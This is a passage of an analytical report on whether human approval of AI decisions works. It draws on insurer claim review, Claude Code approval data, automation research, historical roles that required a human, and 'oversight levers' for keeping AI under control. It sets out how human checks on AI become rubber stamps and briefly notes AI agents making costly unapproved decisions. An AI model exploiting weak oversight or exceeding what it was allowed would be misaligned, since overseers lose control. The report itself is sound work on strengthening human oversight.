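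People also require fewer approvals as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after about 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This may be a sensible use of attention, but it works only if the user notices the problem in time.

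A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since most of the commands are probably safe. To test whether people were reading, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

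The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real programmer. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasise how badly people review, because it published the result while explaining why it was making an automated check the default on several of its plans. Even so, the owner of an approval step that catches very little can remove it without giving up much protection. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems in use.

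### Losing the skill and keeping the blame

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper on factory automation. Friedrichsen's *AI and the ironies of automation* applies its arguments to AI agents. Automation leaves people to step in when the machine fails, but takes away the daily practice that keeps them skilled enough to do it. They also have to watch for rare problems, although even a motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when little is happening. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A physician could likewise sign her 500th file of the day without noticing what it says.

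*The Institutional Window* (2026) turns the point about practice into a formula for the smallest share of cases, *h*, that people must work on actively to keep their skill:

*h* = γ / (φ × π + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much people learn from dealing with a failure, and γ is how fast unused skill fades. If γ is a tenth of φ, people must work on half the cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, but on 91% when it fails 1% of the time. Automating the work would then save very little. The formula assumes people learn only from the AI's failures, which seems too pessimistic for a physician reading varied files. If checking a correct answer taught her as much as catching a wrong one, a more reliable AI would not require more practice.

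Someone who can't realistically catch the mistakes may still take the blame for them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the technology and the company behind it by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She wasn't blameless, since she could have braked and prosecutors said she had been streaming a television show. But her job was to keep watching a car that usually drove itself, a task Bainbridge thought people couldn't do for long.

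The Cigna lawsuits show that blame doesn't always fall on the person closest to the decision, since the patients sued the company and not the doctors who signed the denials. An insurer might still want a physician's name on each denial, if only so it can say that a physician decided.

### Designs that make the approval count

Critics doubt that better design can fix human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds mixed evidence and notes the irony that organisations often buy AI systems to avoid human error, then rely on humans to catch the systems' errors. But several designs have some support.

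The best-supported remedy is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research finding that this reduces over-reliance, while explanations from the AI help only when checking its answer is easier than doing the task alone. For the insurer's physician, this would mean reading the original records and writing down her own view first, which would use up most of the time the software was supposed to save. A gain in accuracy isn't guaranteed either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but did not clearly outperform the AI working alone.

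The evidence for protecting reviewers' time is weaker than one might expect. In the pathology experiment, the rate of automation bias stayed at about 7% under time pressure, although the resulting errors seemed to be larger. Extra time may therefore reduce the size of errors without making reviewers more sceptical. Reviewers still need more time if they have only 36 seconds for a file that takes several minutes to read.

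To address the problem of pay, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in some of the AI outputs and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one she catches. If 2% of files contain a planted error and the bonus is $500, careful reading earns her an extra $10 a file on average, however rarely the AI makes real mistakes. That is enough to pay for her effort in the earlier example, where an accuracy bonus would have had to be $10,000. The planted errors have to look like real ones, or she will learn to spot only the fakes. Yin and colleagues tested the idea in theory and simulations, not on human reviewers. Airports already do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans.

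A right to override the AI matters only if it is easy to use. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI, and they corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort. An insurer creates the same problem if its reviewers can approve a denial with one click but must write a justification to reject it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) recommends testing whether reviewers can still detect failures after long exposure to the system, because they may become less alert over the months.

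Asking for fewer approvals may help more than any of these. Claude Code users rejected only 3% of requests to run a command or change a file, but 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work, perhaps partly because people have stronger opinions about plans. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found experimentally that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, and that the best policy was to automate those cases and leave the uncertain ones to people.

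For the insurer, this would mean having the physician review 80 files for 6 minutes each instead of 800 for 36 seconds each. Suppose 40 of the 800 decisions are wrong, and the physician catches a tenth of them, or four, in 36-second reviews. If the software's 80 least certain decisions include 20 of the mistakes, and she catches 70% of those in 6-minute reviews, she corrects 14. But the software would have to estimate its uncertainty accurately, and the insurer would send out the other 720 decisions unread. The insurer couldn't do this with denials where the law requires a clinician to evaluate each one. If all 800 decisions were denials, giving each one 6 minutes would take ten physicians.

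## Will people go on wanting a human to decide?

People will probably stop insisting on a human where they care mainly about the result, but may go on wanting one where they care who has power over them. Trust in human decision-makers combines three things that can fade at different speeds. The first is the belief that people make fewer mistakes than software, which a good enough record from software could end. The second is the wish for someone to answer for mistakes, which a company might satisfy by explaining its decisions and paying promptly for its errors. The third is a preference for a human regardless of how good the decision is, which neither of these would change.

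### What experiments have found

Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to rely on an algorithm, even one that outperforms people. In a 2015 paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human for forecasts, such as how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human, because they had also seen it make mistakes. In a 2018 follow-up, people were far more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustment was too small to help much.

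Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite in 2019, which they called algorithm appreciation. When people estimated quantities, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, they relied more on the same advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. The type of task seems to explain part of the difference. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) summarises the research as finding that reactions depend on whether a task seems objective or subjective. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts, so an insurer's physicians may resist software longer than its patients do.

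Some of the clearest early evidence that people are averse to machine decisions comes from medicine. In a 2019 paper, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge reported offering students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would do it, compared with 26% when a computer would, although the researchers described both as equally accurate. They attributed the gap to "uniqueness neglect", people's worry that a machine will overlook what is unusual about their case.

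Two recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, suggest that aversion to AI is modest on average and shrinking. Both measure it with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average responses divided by how widely responses vary. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average of −0.21. If responses follow a bell curve, this means the average response to AI is lower than about 58% of responses to the alternative. Aversion was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic experiments.

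*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers 163 studies with 82,078 people and finds that the average combines two opposite effects. People preferred AI (*d* = 0.27) when it seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't seem to need personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). MIT Sloan gives predicting a product's sales as an example of a task for which people prefer AI. The patient with the hip claim might never prefer AI, however accurate the software, if she thinks her case needs individual attention.

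### What people say and what they choose

People who worry about AI may still let it make some decisions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping it under human control. Someone could hold both views and still let software renew a prescription, because "human control" could mean being able to switch AI off rather than having a person make every decision. In the same survey, 10% had used AI or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. That is a small share, but it would amount to more than 25 million adults nationwide.

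Questions about a particular decision are more informative than general ones. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose repeatedly between two hypothetical hiring systems with randomly varied features. People were about 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human made the decision rather than AI alone. Cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10% had almost the same effect.

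The right to have a human re-examine a rejection added 16 points, and it was worth about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If people wanted the appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when mistakes were three times as common. This is good evidence that part of the preference doesn't depend on quality. However, the job seekers didn't know how well the appeals worked, and they gave up nothing by choosing a human.

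Real applicants were more relaxed about AI, at least as an interviewer. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Nearly four in five of those given a choice picked the AI, possibly because it was more convenient, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers, contrary to professional recruiters' forecasts. But human recruiters made every hiring decision, and applicants who are happy to be interviewed by AI may still want a person to decide whether to hire them.

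People can also trust an AI without changing what they do. In Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants divided a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI much more trustworthy than the human advisers (*d* = 0.92), but average donations were £25.80 in the AI group, £28.30 in the human group and £30.40 in the group that had no discussion, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

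The human advisers were strangers with no special expertise, so the result doesn't show that people would trust ChatGPT over their doctor. The AI also endorsed the person's own plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. An adviser can earn a lot of trust by agreeing with people. This is harder for an insurer, because it has to refuse some claims.

### Would patients accept an AI's decision?

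The belief that doctors are more accurate than AI is becoming harder to defend. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* in which the company's AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

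The comparison is less damaging to doctors than it looks. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026) relays TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would normally handle such hard cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation also didn't establish whether patients would be better off. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital on a study of real patients.

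OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health. Yet in a 2023 Pew survey, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose them and recommend treatment. The same person can use a chatbot and object to a doctor relying on AI, because someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can ignore the answer and see a doctor anyway.

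Utah's prescription pilot offers some evidence on how people respond when AI makes the decision. Residents can pay $4 to renew any of about 190 medicines through Doctronic. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors later examined, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. The low numbers don't prove that patients are refusing to let AI decide. Many may not know about the service, and doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out.

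The organised opposition has come from doctors. In March, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the programme (Perrone 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The state has instead let in more companies, and two large health systems have signed on (Bruce 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### How insurance can replace personal trust

The choice to use AI is often made by a hospital, bank or employer rather than by the patient, customer or worker it affects. These organizations don't need to trust the software in the way a patient trusts a doctor. They can pay for an outside audit of the system, demand a warranty that makes the developer pay if the system performs worse than promised, or buy liability insurance so that an insurer pays if somebody sues. Shoppers rely on a similar arrangement when they give their card details to an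 unfamiliar website, knowing that the card company will probably refund them if something goes wrong.

Fortune (2026) reports that Doctronic bought a malpractice policy that covers its AI. The policy might reassure a pharmacy, but it gives the patient only part of what a responsible doctor provides. Nonalgorithmic writes that Doctronic's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, law professor Michelle Mello says the courts haven't yet worked out whether such a company has a doctor's responsibility.

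Liability insurance can lead a company to keep a human reviewer or remove one, depending on how much the liability insurer knows. Suppose each harmful mistake by a health insurer's software costs the company $50,000, and its liability insurer charges 40% more than the losses it expects. A physician's review costs $18 and catches half of the mistakes, which halves the premium.

| Error rate the liability insurer assumes | Cost per claim without review | Cost per claim with review |
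|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $70 | $53 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $7 | $21.50 |

If the liability insurer has little data and assumes the higher error rate, the health insurer saves money by keeping the physician. Once enough data confirm the lower rate, the health insurer saves money by dismissing her, unless the law requires her review.

### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, American insurers including W. R. Berkley and Great American sought to exclude AI claims from some business policies. That same year, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from faulty chatbots through a company called Armilla.

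The exclusions have since spread. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, offers three exclusions that remove cover for various injuries and damage "arising out of" generative AI. A lawyer in Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, says more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use them. Lucas (2026), *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, finds that exclusions are spreading through professional liability policies too.

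Cyber insurers have been more accommodating. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most are clarifying how existing cover applies to AI instead of excluding it. But some in the industry are discussing excluding losses from agents that work as designed and still make an expensive decision. For a firm that wants to replace its managers, those may be the most important losses to insure. For example, an agent with permission to buy stock could order far too much without any hack or breach.

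Insurers also worry about one model failing at many companies at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. If every firm uses the same model and all the losses happen together, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. Better data on error rates wouldn't remove this risk, so insurers could keep some exclusions even after those rates are well known.

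For now, insurers probably do little to slow the replacement of human decision-makers. An AI exclusion in an insurance policy doesn't forbid a company from using AI, and a large company can bear its own losses. Erin Kenneally argues in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that many companies don't know they have lost cover. She has a commercial interest in the problem, because her company sells evidence that helps insurers price AI risk. If she is right, though, those companies have no reason to slow down because of the exclusions. Verisk's description of its exclusions also mentions no exception for AI output that a person has approved. If courts find no such exception in the wording, keeping a human reviewer wouldn't restore the cover.

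Insurers' AI exclusions constrain small firms more, because their customers and landlords often demand proof of insurance. New products may ease this constraint. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk. This would do much of what a manager's approval is supposed to do. But Harbor's $10 million would cover only two claims of $5 million, so it would need backing from larger insurers to replace many managers.

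### Roles in which being human matters

For people who want a jury of equals, a verdict has authority partly because the jurors could one day be on trial themselves. Voters may likewise want a representative who has to live under the laws she passes. Software would not meet either wish, even if it were more accurate than a person and insured against mistakes.

So far, voters have shown little interest in letting an AI decide. In 2024 a candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promised to let a chatbot make the decisions and received 327 votes, about 3%. He was obscure and his AI was much weaker than today's, so the result is weak evidence of how a popular candidate with a good one would do. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement but kept the legal responsibility himself.

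The preference may last partly because individuals can't easily trade these roles away. A voter who would accept an AI mayor needs most of the city to agree, whereas a patient can choose a cheaper insurance policy without human review on her own. Still, people do give up human judgement when they get something in return. Well over 90% of criminal convictions in America come from guilty pleas, often in exchange for a lighter sentence, so most of these defendants never face a jury.

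Familiarity could also weaken the preference. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that talking to an AI about personal matters shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen to talk to one. If that holds for decisions, people might come to accept AI judgement after an employer or insurer imposes it on them. They may also struggle to tell whether they are getting a human. In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, only 64% of the participants who were truthfully told they were chatting with a person believed it.

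The preference for a human decision-maker could last but lose much of its effect, as a rule requiring human approval can. A mayor might win an election by promising that a human would always run the city, then ask an AI what to do before every decision.

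## How have earlier requirements for a human ended?

Earlier requirements for a human have ended in four ways: the rule was repealed, the human's role became a formality, the process was redesigned, or the work moved to a place without the rule. Some roles lasted for decades after they were technically unnecessary, while others disappeared within a few years of a workable alternative. The dates below are partly judgements, because a machine can work in a test long before anyone would rely on it.

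| Role | When the technology worked | When the role ended or shrank | Main defenders | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift operator | 1925 (design), 1950 (office building) | Nearly gone in America by 1990 | Operators' unions, nervous passengers | Redesign |
| Flight engineer | 1947 (DC-6), 1967 (Boeing 737) | 1965 in law, 1981 on United's 737s | Pilots' and engineers' unions | Repeal, then the end of union agreements |
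| Petrol attendant in Oregon | 1947 | 2023 | Station owners, drivers who liked the service | Repeal |
| Floor trader of German bond futures in London | 1990 | 1998 | Members of the exchange | Relocation |
| Notary in the same room as the signer | 2012 | By 2025 in most American states | Lawyers and officials worried about fraud | Reduction to a video call |
| Second crew member on American freight trains | In use elsewhere by 2013 | Still there | Rail unions | A new rule in 2024 |
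| Second airline pilot | Not yet shown to be as safe | Still there | Pilots' unions | The rule has lasted |

### Lift operators

Push-button lifts served private houses and small blocks of flats from the 1890s. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* describes how engineers at Otis then adapted them for large buildings. In February 1925 they applied for a patent on a lift that stopped at the right floors by itself but still had an operator to press the buttons, work the doors and start the car. In May they applied for a patent on a lift that needed no operator. They kept the operator in another design, for department stores, partly so that someone could announce what each floor sold.

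Under some codes, landlords could do without lift operators by installing automatic lifts, without anyone repealing a rule. One local code, published by eCode360, requires a competent operator aged at least 18 to be in charge of every passenger lift, but exempts fully automatic push-button lifts. New York City's *Article 14. Elevators* (1938) already defined a "self-service elevator".

Passengers took longer to persuade. Gizmodo quotes the historian Lee Gray on people who walked into an automatic lift, saw no operator and walked out. But in 1945 New York's operators went on strike, which kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in taxes. The strike showed landlords how much they depended on the operators, which gave them a reason to buy automatic lifts. According to an engineer quoted by The Health Care Blog, the first operatorless lift went into a Dallas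 office building in 1950. In 1953, according to a news report in Pessimists Archive, a Chicago union with 4,000 members began a campaign against the new lifts.

The number of elevator operators in New York fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, or about 9% a year, according to a union president's count cited in Real Time 1960s. Atkinson and Wu (2017), in *False Alarmism*, found 114,473 operators in the 1950 American census and essentially none by 1990. A few operators stayed on after passengers could press the buttons themselves. The House of Representatives kept staffed elevators for its members until Republicans won a majority in 1994 and ended the practice.

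### Flight engineers

Repealing a rule may not remove the role, as American airlines found with flight engineers. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) describes how the rule began. The DC-6 airliner entered service in 1947 with a cockpit designed for two. After a series of accidents, pilots and engineers argued that heavier traffic and more complex aircraft called for a third person. Most manufacturers disagreed, and airlines pointed out that domestic flights no longer needed someone to repair the aircraft at remote airfields. In 1948 the regulator required a flight engineer on any airliner with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds.

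In 1965 a new regulator replaced the weight limit with a test of the crew's workload, and two years later it approved the Boeing 737 for a crew of two. United Airlines' pilots still wanted three, and in 1970 arbitrators gave them a third crew member for the length of their next contract. Three other airlines followed. When one of them, Wien, cut its crews to two in 1977, its pilots went on strike, and a presidential board settled the dispute in 1979. United flew its 737s with crews of three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

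That year McLucas and colleagues concluded that safety did not justify a third crew member on the newest jets either. Aircraft with two-person crews already made 42% of scheduled passenger departures, and American airlines had no fatal accidents on their regular passenger flights in 1980. The task force also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981) called the result a blow to the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), whose agreement with the government had averted a walkout and led to the inquiry. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* presents the third crew member as a sensible precaution until testing had proved that two were enough.

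### Petrol attendants

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and Oregon in 1951, shortly after the first modern self-service stations opened in California. Supporters warned of fires. By the early 1980s drivers in the rest of the country pumped most of their own petrol, but both bans stayed in place.

Oregon lifted its ban on self-service gas in stages. It first let drivers in rural counties pump their own gas at night, then at any hour, and it suspended the ban elsewhere during the pandemic and some heatwaves. Each exception gave drivers experience of refueling without an attendant. In 2023 the state allowed self-service everywhere, though stations in the more populous counties had to keep attendants for at least half their pumps. That left New Jersey as the only state with a ban.

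### Traders and notaries

A human role can end much faster when the work can move elsewhere. In the mid-1990s, traders shouting on the floor of LIFFE, London's futures exchange, handled most of the trade in German government bond futures. An electronic exchange in Frankfurt had offered a similar contract since 1990, and its members could trade from screens in other countries. Between early 1997 and late 1998, almost the whole market moved to Frankfurt. The move did not require LIFFE to change its rules, and LIFFE closed its trading floor in 2000.

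Notarised documents still require a notary, but in most US states the notary no longer has to be in the room with the signer. In 2012 Virginia began letting its notaries witness signatures by video, even when the signer was in another state. States generally recognise each other's notarised documents, so a state that insisted on a meeting in person could do little to stop its residents from using a Virginia notary. More than 40 states had passed similar laws by 2025. The same kind of competition between states could weaken a ban on AI managers if Delaware allowed them.

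The American notary survives partly because the job was already close to a formality. A notary in France or Germany advises on a transaction and drafts the documents, but an American notary mostly checks that signers are who they say they are and are signing willingly. States often cap the fee at $15 or less, so replacing the notary saves almost nothing.

An employer can also escape most state insurance rules without relocating, by paying its workers' medical claims itself instead of buying insurance. Its health plan then comes under federal law. If a state's rule made physician review expensive, a large employer could avoid the rule by starting to pay claims itself.

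### How much delay did the requirements cause?

People can keep a job for decades after a machine could do it, even if no law protects them. Inventors had mechanical call switching in the 1880s, but the American phone company AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last switchboard operators in 1978 (Conversable Economist, *Telephone Operators*, 2024). In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) attribute much of the delay to the fact that AT&T couldn't change switching without changing nearly everything else it did.

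The time between an invention and the end of a role overstates how long a requirement preserved that role. A better measure is how much longer the role lasted where the requirement applied than where it didn't. Oregon's gas station attendants lasted 76 years after self-service began, but drivers elsewhere took about 35 years to switch, so the state's ban on self-service probably added around 40 years. United received its first 737 in 1968 and flew the type with a third crew member until 1981, so the union's agreements added about 13 years. These are only two estimates, for very different kinds of protection.

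### The second person on a freight train

A role can also gain legal protection after it has started to disappear. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, with no federal rule on their size. In July 2013, an oil train with a one-person crew rolled away after its driver had parked it for the night. It derailed in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, and the fire killed 47 people.

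The American regulator proposed a two-person minimum for train crews in 2016 but dropped it in 2019, because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. A court overturned that decision in 2021, and the regulator adopted a two-person rule in 2024, after receiving about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour. Six railways and two trade groups sued, while unions and 16 states defended the rule. According to the train drivers' union BLET, the Trump administration also defended it, although the previous administration had written it.

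On 11 August 2026 the court upheld the rule by two votes to one, holding that the regulator could act on research, testimony and worrying trends without waiting for enough crashes to prove the danger statistically. In 2019 the lack of data had been a reason to have no rule, but under the 2024 rule a large railway must show that a one-person crew would be "as safe or safer". Smaller railways that carry no hazardous materials usually need only notify the regulator and adopt some safety procedures.

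Rinehart points out that European countries have switched to one-person freight crews. This suggests that the second person isn't always necessary, but some American trains are nearly three miles long, and the driver can't easily leave the cab to inspect a fault at the far end. The court's opinion also mentions eight safety tasks that the conductor (the second crew member) performs but the newest automatic braking systems don't.

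### The second airline pilot

American rules have required a copilot on larger airliners since 1931, when the threshold was 15 passengers or 15,000 pounds. Few aircraft were that big, so most passengers still flew with one pilot. Nearly a century later, FLYER shows an Airbus A350 taxiing, taking off and landing itself while two pilots held their hands over the controls.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied leaving a single pilot at the controls during quieter parts of a flight, and having only one pilot for the whole flight. In January 2025 it postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). In June it concluded from its study that equal safety with one pilot "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" in today's cockpits (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). Pilots'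 unions had strongly opposed the plan, and Airbus was expected to continue its own research (AFM.aero, *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns*, 2025).

ALPA's *Maintain Pilot Staffing Levels* argues that people on board can see, feel, smell and hear trouble before the best sensors detect it. That may become less true as sensors improve. A harder problem is that a lone pilot might have a heart attack, and the aircraft would then have to land without help, perhaps in bad weather or with a failed engine. A successful demonstration with two healthy pilots watching doesn't show that it could. It is therefore not yet clear that the second pilot's role has outlasted its purpose.

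### What predicts survival?

Whether the work can move elsewhere seems to be the best predictor of whether a requirement for a human ends quickly. Trading in German bond futures could move to Frankfurt, but an Oregon driver was unlikely to leave the state to fill a tank, and a railway can't move its track. A role can still disappear when the work is tied to a place, as the lift operator's did.

Visible danger helps a role survive, especially when one accident can kill many people. The Lac-Mégantic rail disaster led the regulator to consider two-person crews again after decades of shrinking crews. But people can also get used to a danger or find another way to address it. In 1963 some women in New York refused to board an empty automatic lift, and some newer buildings responded by installing television cameras in the lifts instead of bringing back operators.

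Organised professions seem better at delaying the end of a requirement for a human than at preventing it. Unions fought to keep lift operators and flight engineers, but both roles disappeared. Unions may do better with allies. Passengers who want two pilots are more persuasive to legislators than the union alone because they have no financial interest in pilots' jobs.

The low cost to each passenger also matters. If a second pilot costs an airline $250 an hour, that adds $3.33 per passenger on a two-hour flight with 150 passengers, or less than 2% of a $200 ticket. Few passengers would give up the second pilot to save that much. But an airline that flies a million such flights a year could save $500 million, so it has more reason to press for the change than any passenger has to resist it.

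The cost of a required human review can also look high or low depending on what it is compared with. Once AI does the rest of the work, the physician's review is nearly all of what the insurer's claims department spends to process a claim, but it adds less than 0.4% to the price of a $5,000 nursing stay.

The wording of a rule may matter as much as any of these. The lift code exempted automatic lifts and the 1965 aviation rule based crew size on workload, so better machines could remove the need for a person without another change in the law. Oregon's ban applied however safe the pumps became, and only the legislature could end it. Similarly, AI would more easily satisfy a law that requires an "accurate review" of a medical claim than one that requires a physician.

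### Limits of the comparison

These well-known cases are a poor sample because people remember roles that lasted surprisingly long or ended dramatically, and forget requirements that a regulator quietly deleted. It also seems unusual for an occupation to disappear completely. Time's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away* describes research by the economist James Bessen on 271 occupations in the 1950 census. By 2010 only one of them, the lift operator, had vanished largely because of automation.

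Most of the cases also involve operating a machine. A lift operator chose when to close the doors but had no authority to make binding decisions for the passengers. Notaries come closer to having that authority, because their signature has legal force, but they don't decide whether a sale should go ahead. None of the cases shows what would happen to judges or physicians, who can refuse people something important. People may also want them to be human for reasons unrelated to skill.

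AI could also threaten many professions at once. Pilots never had to compete for legislators' attention with doctors, lawyers and accountants defending their own roles at the same time. Those professions might form a powerful alliance, or they might not support one another because each would like to pay less for the others' services.

AI can also help people argue for changing the rules. A large railway that wants one-person crews has to prepare a detailed risk assessment and then go through 60 days of public comment. An AI agent could draft the assessment in hours and write 13,500 comments for either side almost as quickly. This would shorten delays caused by the work of making a case, but it would help less where a union could still strike.

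## Can the remaining human inputs be used to keep AI under control?

Some human inputs can help keep AI under control, but only if the people who supply them can refuse, know when to refuse, and can enforce the refusal. Slowing an AI down is not enough. If an insurer's physician signs every denial after 36 seconds, the software can deny claims only as fast as she signs, but she has almost no control over it. A manager who can suspend the software has more control, even though she doesn't slow it on an ordinary day, because she can stop it within minutes if patients start reporting wrongful denials.

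Delay can still help, because it gives people time to notice a problem and agree on what to do. But they also need a way to act.

### Five conditions

An oversight lever is a human-held input whose holders can withhold it to stop or change what an AI system does. An input works as a lever to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. **No ready substitute exists.** If a machine can supply the input, or the firm can redesign the process to avoid it, refusing only moves the work elsewhere.
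2. **The holders can afford to refuse.** A physician who would lose her job over a refusal may sign against her own judgement.
3. **They know when to refuse.** Someone who sees only the software's summary can't object to what it leaves out.
4. **Nobody can replace them one at a time.** An insurer may be unable to do without physicians as a group and still find it easy to replace any one of them.
5. **They keep the ability up.** People need practice to recognise a bad decision, and they need enough staff to take over if they stop the software.

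Failing one or two conditions can make an otherwise good lever ineffective. Suppose a physician recognises 80% of the dangerous decisions that reach her, but refuses only half of those because she fears for her job. When she does refuse, the insurer finds a more compliant colleague 70% of the time. She then stops 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 12%, of the dangerous decisions. If her job were protected and she refused every decision she recognised as dangerous, she would stop 24%. If the insurer also couldn't take the file to somebody else, she would stop 80%. Training her to recognise every dangerous decision, with nothing else changed, would raise the original 12% only to 15%.

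### How the four inputs compare

| Input | No ready substitute | Can afford to refuse | Know when to refuse | Hard to replace one at a time | Ability lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standing | Partly: the law may demand a person, but firms can redesign the process | Judges can; nominees and employed signers often can't | Weak if the signer sees only a summary | True of judges, not of nominees | Yes while the law stands, since signing takes no practice |
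| Physical action | True of most work today, less so as robots improve | Rarely, because refusing costs pay | Weak for single errands, better for staff who see the whole business | True only of scarce teams who act together | Fades as robots take over |
| Verification | Partly: computers check proofs, and AI can check some other work | Depends on whether the employer wants errors found | Best of the four, given time and the original records | No, because the firm can ask another expert | Weak, because skill fades without practice |
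| Trust | True where people want a person | Customers with alternatives can; patients whose employer picks the insurer can't | Weak, because people rarely see how a decision came about | True of voters, not of single customers | Uncertain, because people may get used to AI |

No input meets all five conditions everywhere, but one can make up for another's weakness. For example, a physician who discovers a pattern of wrongful denials may be unable to stop it herself. If she can safely report it to a regulator with the power to suspend the software, her knowledge and the regulator's authority together give people much more control over the software than either would alone.

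American federal judges probably come closest to meeting all five. They serve for life, Congress can't cut their pay, they hear from both sides, and a company can't dismiss a judge whose ruling it dislikes. They also keep their skill by deciding cases. But they act only when somebody sues, which may be years after the harm began, and companies can sometimes send disputes to private arbitration.

### If institutions stop needing people

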